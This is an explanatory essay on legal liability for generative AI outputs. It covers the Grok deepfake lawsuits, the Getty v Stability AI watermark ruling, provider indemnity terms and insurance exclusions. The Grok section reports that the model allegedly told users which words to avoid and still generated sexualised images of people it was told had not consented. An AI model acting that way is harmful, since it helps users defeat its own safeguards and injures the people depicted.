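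### The litigation over Grok

The court cases suggest that Grok's safeguards worked poorly, although most of the evidence so far comes from people suing the company. The clearest ruling came in a Dutch case brought by Offlimits, a centre that deals with online abuse (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). X and xAI said they had installed filters that rejected certain requests, but Offlimits submitted screenshots of sexualised images of a real person that it had obtained after the companies added them.

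On 26 March 2026 the court found that the companies had not shown their measures worked. It banned them from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that this amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. A few screenshots can't show how often a filter fails, but a provider that had measured its detection rate would have had a better response to them.

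In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators found image moderation inconsistent and say Grok told users which words to avoid. If so, at least one filter matched words in the prompt, and a check on the finished image would have been harder to evade. Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety, so a provider that exaggerates how well its filter works can create a separate legal problem for itself.

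X's safety team says it has blocked prompts that could produce such images, and blames users who worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". But Claims Journal also reports that Reuters tested Grok in February, after the company announced new limits, and Grok still generated sexualised images when users openly warned it that the people shown hadn't consented.

*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the court to order permanent safeguards. xAI replies that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy. That could be a reasonable defence of a crude cartoon, but it is much weaker for an image that viewers take for a photograph. A proposed class action in California also continues, after a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas.

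Minnesota passed a law that would be unusually easy to build into a filter. It bans companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A filter could check most of that by comparing the generated image with the original. The law took effect on 1 August, but an appeals court suspended it on 2 October at xAI's request. News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the ban violates freedom of speech.

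### Trade marks and generated watermarks

A trade mark tells buyers which business is behind a product. In the United States, infringement usually depends on likelihood of confusion, meaning that ordinary buyers would probably think the goods came from the mark's owner or had the owner's approval. Courts consider how similar the marks and the goods are, how distinctive the owner's mark is and whether anyone has actually been confused. Delta can be a trade mark for both an airline and a brand of taps because the products are so different.

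Britain's Trade Marks Act 1994 has a similar test in section 10(2). Under section 10(1), using an identical mark for identical goods or services infringes without proof of confusion.

The photo agency Getty Images relied on both sections in the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had produced pictures with watermarks like those of Getty and its iStock brand, which could make people think Getty had supplied or licensed the pictures. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found infringement under both sections, but only for watermarks from early versions of the model. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) says the result mostly depended on the model version, how users had accessed it and the type of watermark.

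Getty lost on copyright. The judge held that the model's weights are not an "infringing copy" of the training images, whereas the German court in the GEMA case treated memorised text inside a model as a copy. Mondaq reports that she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

Stable Diffusion probably learned the watermarks because they appeared on so many training images. Deduplication would not have removed them, because each one was on a different photograph. A developer could exclude watermarked pictures from training or scan generated images for the marks. Generated watermarks may have misshapen letters that a text search would miss, so the scan has to recognize distorted marks. False alarms would do little harm, because users rarely need a new picture with a stock agency's watermark on it.

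Most other marks are harder to filter, even though the registers are public. The registers include ordinary words such as "apple" and "shell", and a filter that blocked every registered logo would also block lawful uses in news pictures, product reviews and street scenes. Identifying infringement requires knowing what the user plans to sell, so a check makes more sense when someone asks for a logo for a new business.

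Mondaq describes the infringements in Getty as historic and extremely limited, but the court ruled on particular examples and did not measure how often the model produced watermarks. A developer could measure that by generating several thousand pictures from ordinary prompts and counting the watermarks. It would have to repeat the test for each new version, because Stable Diffusion's results changed between versions.

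## Do indemnities and insurance cover what filters miss?

When someone sues a business over a model's output, the business's contract with the provider may determine who pays. Many providers offer paying customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs and damages. The provider normally takes over the defence and pays the judgment or an approved settlement. An indemnity protects the customer, not the person the output harmed, and it doesn't make an unlawful output lawful.

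Most large providers had promised indemnities by the end of 2023, when JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* listed Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Adobe among them. Providers made these promises mainly to reassure businesses about copyright.

### What the promises cover

The current indemnity wording covers more than copyright. Despite its name, Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment applies to "third-party intellectual property claims" in general. ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* quotes a GitHub clause under which whatever defence a customer's main agreement provides also covers Copilot's suggestions. GitHub replaced those terms for new subscriptions in March 2026, but its *Updates to Customer Terms* describes the new ones as keeping the earlier commitments.

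OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover lawsuits alleging that an output infringes any intellectual property right. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* start with equally broad coverage but exclude "the practice of a patented invention contained in an Output". Google Cloud offers one indemnity for its training data and another for outputs. In terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises to defend customers accused of infringing or misappropriating intellectual property through its services. AWS also has a separate clause for AI outputs.

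| Provider | Copyright | Patents | Trade secrets | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, under the general wording | Yes, under the general wording | Customers with paid commercial Copilots or Azure OpenAI |
| GitHub | Yes | Depends on the main agreement | Depends on the main agreement | Business customers |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, under the general wording | Probably | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers |
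| Anthropic | Yes | Not for using a patented invention in an output | Probably | Paying customers under the commercial terms |
| Google | Yes | Yes, under the general wording | Probably | Customers of listed cloud services |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, under the general wording | Yes, under the general wording | Customers of listed AI services |

An indemnity for intellectual property claims probably covers trade secrets, because they usually count as intellectual property even when a contract doesn't name them. JD Supra reported that Anthropic's earlier terms did name them.

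Indemnities protect customers much less against trade mark claims. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude claims over a trade mark in an output that the customer uses in trade. That exclusion covers the main use of a logo, so a bakery that prints a generated logo on its boxes bears the risk itself.

None of these promises covers defamation or export violations, because neither concerns intellectual property. If an estate agency's chatbot tells a website visitor that a rival agent was convicted of fraud, and the rival sues, the agency has to pay for its own defence. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users that factual statements may be false, and limits most of its other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This limit does not apply to the intellectual property indemnity, but an agency that had paid $2,000 in that period could recover at most $2,000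 from Anthropic for a breach of contract, even if it owed the rival $500,000.

Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to give people or countries access that export law prohibits, so an aerospace company that lets a barred engineer use the model can't pass the penalty on to Anthropic.

Many users get no indemnity. OpenAI excludes test versions of its products, and its output indemnity doesn't name ChatGPT Business, its plan for smaller teams. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes earlier Google terms that also excluded unreleased products. By contrast, GitHub extended its protection to previews in July 2025 for large customers but not individuals, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025). A business that buys AI through another software company may also lack coverage. IPsoft's own indemnity, for example, excludes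 infringement by outputs.

### The duty to keep filters on

GitHub Copilot has a filter that compares its suggestions with public code. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers either to set this filter to "Block" or to have it label matching code with its licence, which they must then comply with.

Businesses that build products on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, must do more to qualify for Microsoft's indemnity. Depending on the product, they must turn on filters for protected text or code and for jailbreaks. They must also test the product for copied material and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sues. If they use a faster setting that shows the answer before the filter has finished, they lose protection for any text the filter later flags.

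Another condition is that the customer instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement. In the BloomScrub experiments, a similar instruction had almost no effect on copying, so a customer could meet this condition without making infringement much less likely.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) points out that Microsoft keeps these requirements on a separate page. Microsoft can change them without changing the main contract, although it generally gives customers of existing services six months to adapt.

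All these safeguards target copying or attempts to get around the filters, and none checks for patent infringement or trade secrets. A customer who switches off the copying filter also loses Microsoft's protection against patent lawsuits, even though the filter couldn't have prevented them. OpenAI has a similar exclusion, but it applies to customers who disabled or ignored "relevant" features, so a customer could argue that a copying filter isn't relevant to a patent claim. Anthropic's indemnity has no filter condition.

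### Changing an output, or knowing too much

Few businesses use an output exactly as the model wrote it. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or used it with non-OpenAI products. On a literal reading, a programmer who renamed one variable would lose the indemnity. Anthropic excludes a lawsuit only to the extent that it arises from modifying the output or combining it with something else, so a harmless edit shouldn't matter. Microsoft allows changes unless the customer knows, or should know, that the result is likely to infringe.

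All three providers' indemnities exclude infringement that the customer knew or should have known about. This is a serious gap for a company accused of inducing its own customers to infringe a patent, because the patent owner has to prove that the company knew the acts were infringing. That same proof would trigger the exclusion. The provider might therefore pay for a successful defence but refuse to pay the damages if the company loses.

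The customer is also responsible for what it types in. If an employee pastes a rival's stolen formula into Claude and the customer uses the answer, Anthropic doesn't have to defend the customer if the rival sues. If the rival sues Anthropic as well, the customer may have to pay for Anthropic's defence.

### One patent lawsuit under two contracts

Suppose a tomato grower asks a coding assistant for a program to water its greenhouses and receives the function that performs all four steps of the invented patent claim. The copying filter is on and finds no match. The grower connects the program to its probes and taps, and the patent's owner sues. Defending the case costs $3 million and the grower loses another $1 million in damages. (These figures are illustrative.)

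If the grower used Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms, the grower would pay the whole $4 million. The patent owner is suing over the use of a patented invention contained in an output, and Anthropic's indemnity excludes such claims even when the output passes a copying filter.

If the grower used GitHub Copilot under a Microsoft volume licence, it would have a much better case. It kept the filter on, had the right to use its prompt and knew nothing of the patent, and the dispute doesn't involve a trade mark. The Copyright Commitment doesn't exclude patents, so Microsoft should pay the $4 million.

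Microsoft could still argue that the Commitment does not cover this claim. The Commitment adds its conditions to those in the customer's main agreement, and Microsoft's standard agreement covers only products that the customer has not modified or combined with anything else. The patented method needs sensors and a valve, which did not come from Microsoft. The grower could reply that Microsoft sells Copilot to people who insert its suggestions into larger systems, so this reading would make the promise nearly worthless for patents. That reply is persuasive, but the grower might have to go to court to establish it. Microsoft's argument would be weaker if the patent covered a purely computational method, such as video compression.

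| What happens | Who pays under Anthropic's terms? | Who pays under Microsoft's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent lawsuit, filter on | The grower | Microsoft, unless the combination with probes and taps excludes it |
| Patent lawsuit, filter off | The grower | The grower |
| Copyright lawsuit over copied code that the filter missed | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| The grower keeps using the function after a convincing warning about the patent | The grower | Probably the grower, at least for the later use |

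### What insurers exclude

A business's own insurance may pay for some of what the indemnity leaves out. Many American companies have commercial general liability insurance, which covers lawsuits over injuries, damaged property and some other harms, including libel. The standard policy excludes most lawsuits over patents, trade secrets and trade marks, and covers copyright infringement mainly when it occurs in the company's own advertising. The tomato grower would probably get nothing, but the estate agency's policy might pay for its libel case.

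New exclusions could remove that protection. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel. A narrower version removes cover only for that last category. Both apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that American courts often read broadly. An insurer could use that phrase to refuse cover in the estate agency's case, and perhaps also in a case about a newsletter that an employee drafted with a chatbot and then approved.

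The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for some policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, whether or not the system generates text.

It is much less clear how many policies contain such exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use them, but AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. Regulatory filings show what an insurer may exclude, which is weak evidence of what it has excluded. A business has to check its own policy, especially at renewal.

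The standard policy excludes libel by companies in the business of publishing, internet search or online content, so AI providers need different insurance, such as a media or technology liability policy. The terms of these policies vary. Government fines, such as those for export violations, are generally uninsurable.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI failures. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched one through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays when a system performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help the estate agency, because a chatbot can libel someone even when it is as accurate as expected.

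### Do indemnities encourage better safeguards?

The argument for indemnities is that they make the company best able to prevent the harm pay for it. A provider can improve a filter once and protect all its customers, while the tomato grower can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. A provider that pays for each infringing output saves money by producing fewer. Microsoft's conditions also give customers a reason to keep filters on and test their products.

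This argument is convincing for copyright, where the provider has the stored text and the tools to compare it with outputs. But providers don't appear to publish how often they pay under these indemnities, so it is hard to tell whether the cost has led any of them to improve a safeguard.

The opposing argument is that the contracts reward customers for using a filter that does nothing about most of these harms. A customer can run the copying filter, see no warnings and assume that the code is legally safe. The exclusion for knowing infringement makes this worse by discouraging patent searches, the safeguard most likely to reveal the problem before the grower installs the program. If the grower pays for a search, finds a doubtful patent and carries on, it may lose Microsoft's protection, whereas if it never searches, it can more easily say that it didn't know.

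Providers can also withdraw an indemnity when it becomes expensive. In February 2026 AWS told customers that it would no longer cover patent lawsuits over audio and video formats in six media services, as The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers* reports. AWS had failed to agree on fees with patent owners. AWS's terms for one of those services, GameLift Streams, now exclude patent lawsuits over encoding and decoding. These services aren't language models, but language model providers would have the same incentive if patent lawsuits over generated code became common.

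Anthropic's patent exclusion is easier to defend when the customer is a large manufacturer, which knows what it plans to sell and can pay a patent lawyer, than when it is a small grower. The case for making the provider pay is stronger for defamation, because the estate agency can't see how the model generated the text, while the provider could check an accusation against its source before the visitor reads it.

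A better contract would tie each promise to a safeguard against the same harm. A provider could cover patent lawsuits if the customer searched for relevant patents before launch and acted on serious warnings, and agree not to treat the search as proof of knowledge. It could cover defamation if the customer left the source check on. To set a price, the provider or its insurer would need to know how often those safeguards fail, but providers have published far fewer failure rates for defamation and patents than for weapons.
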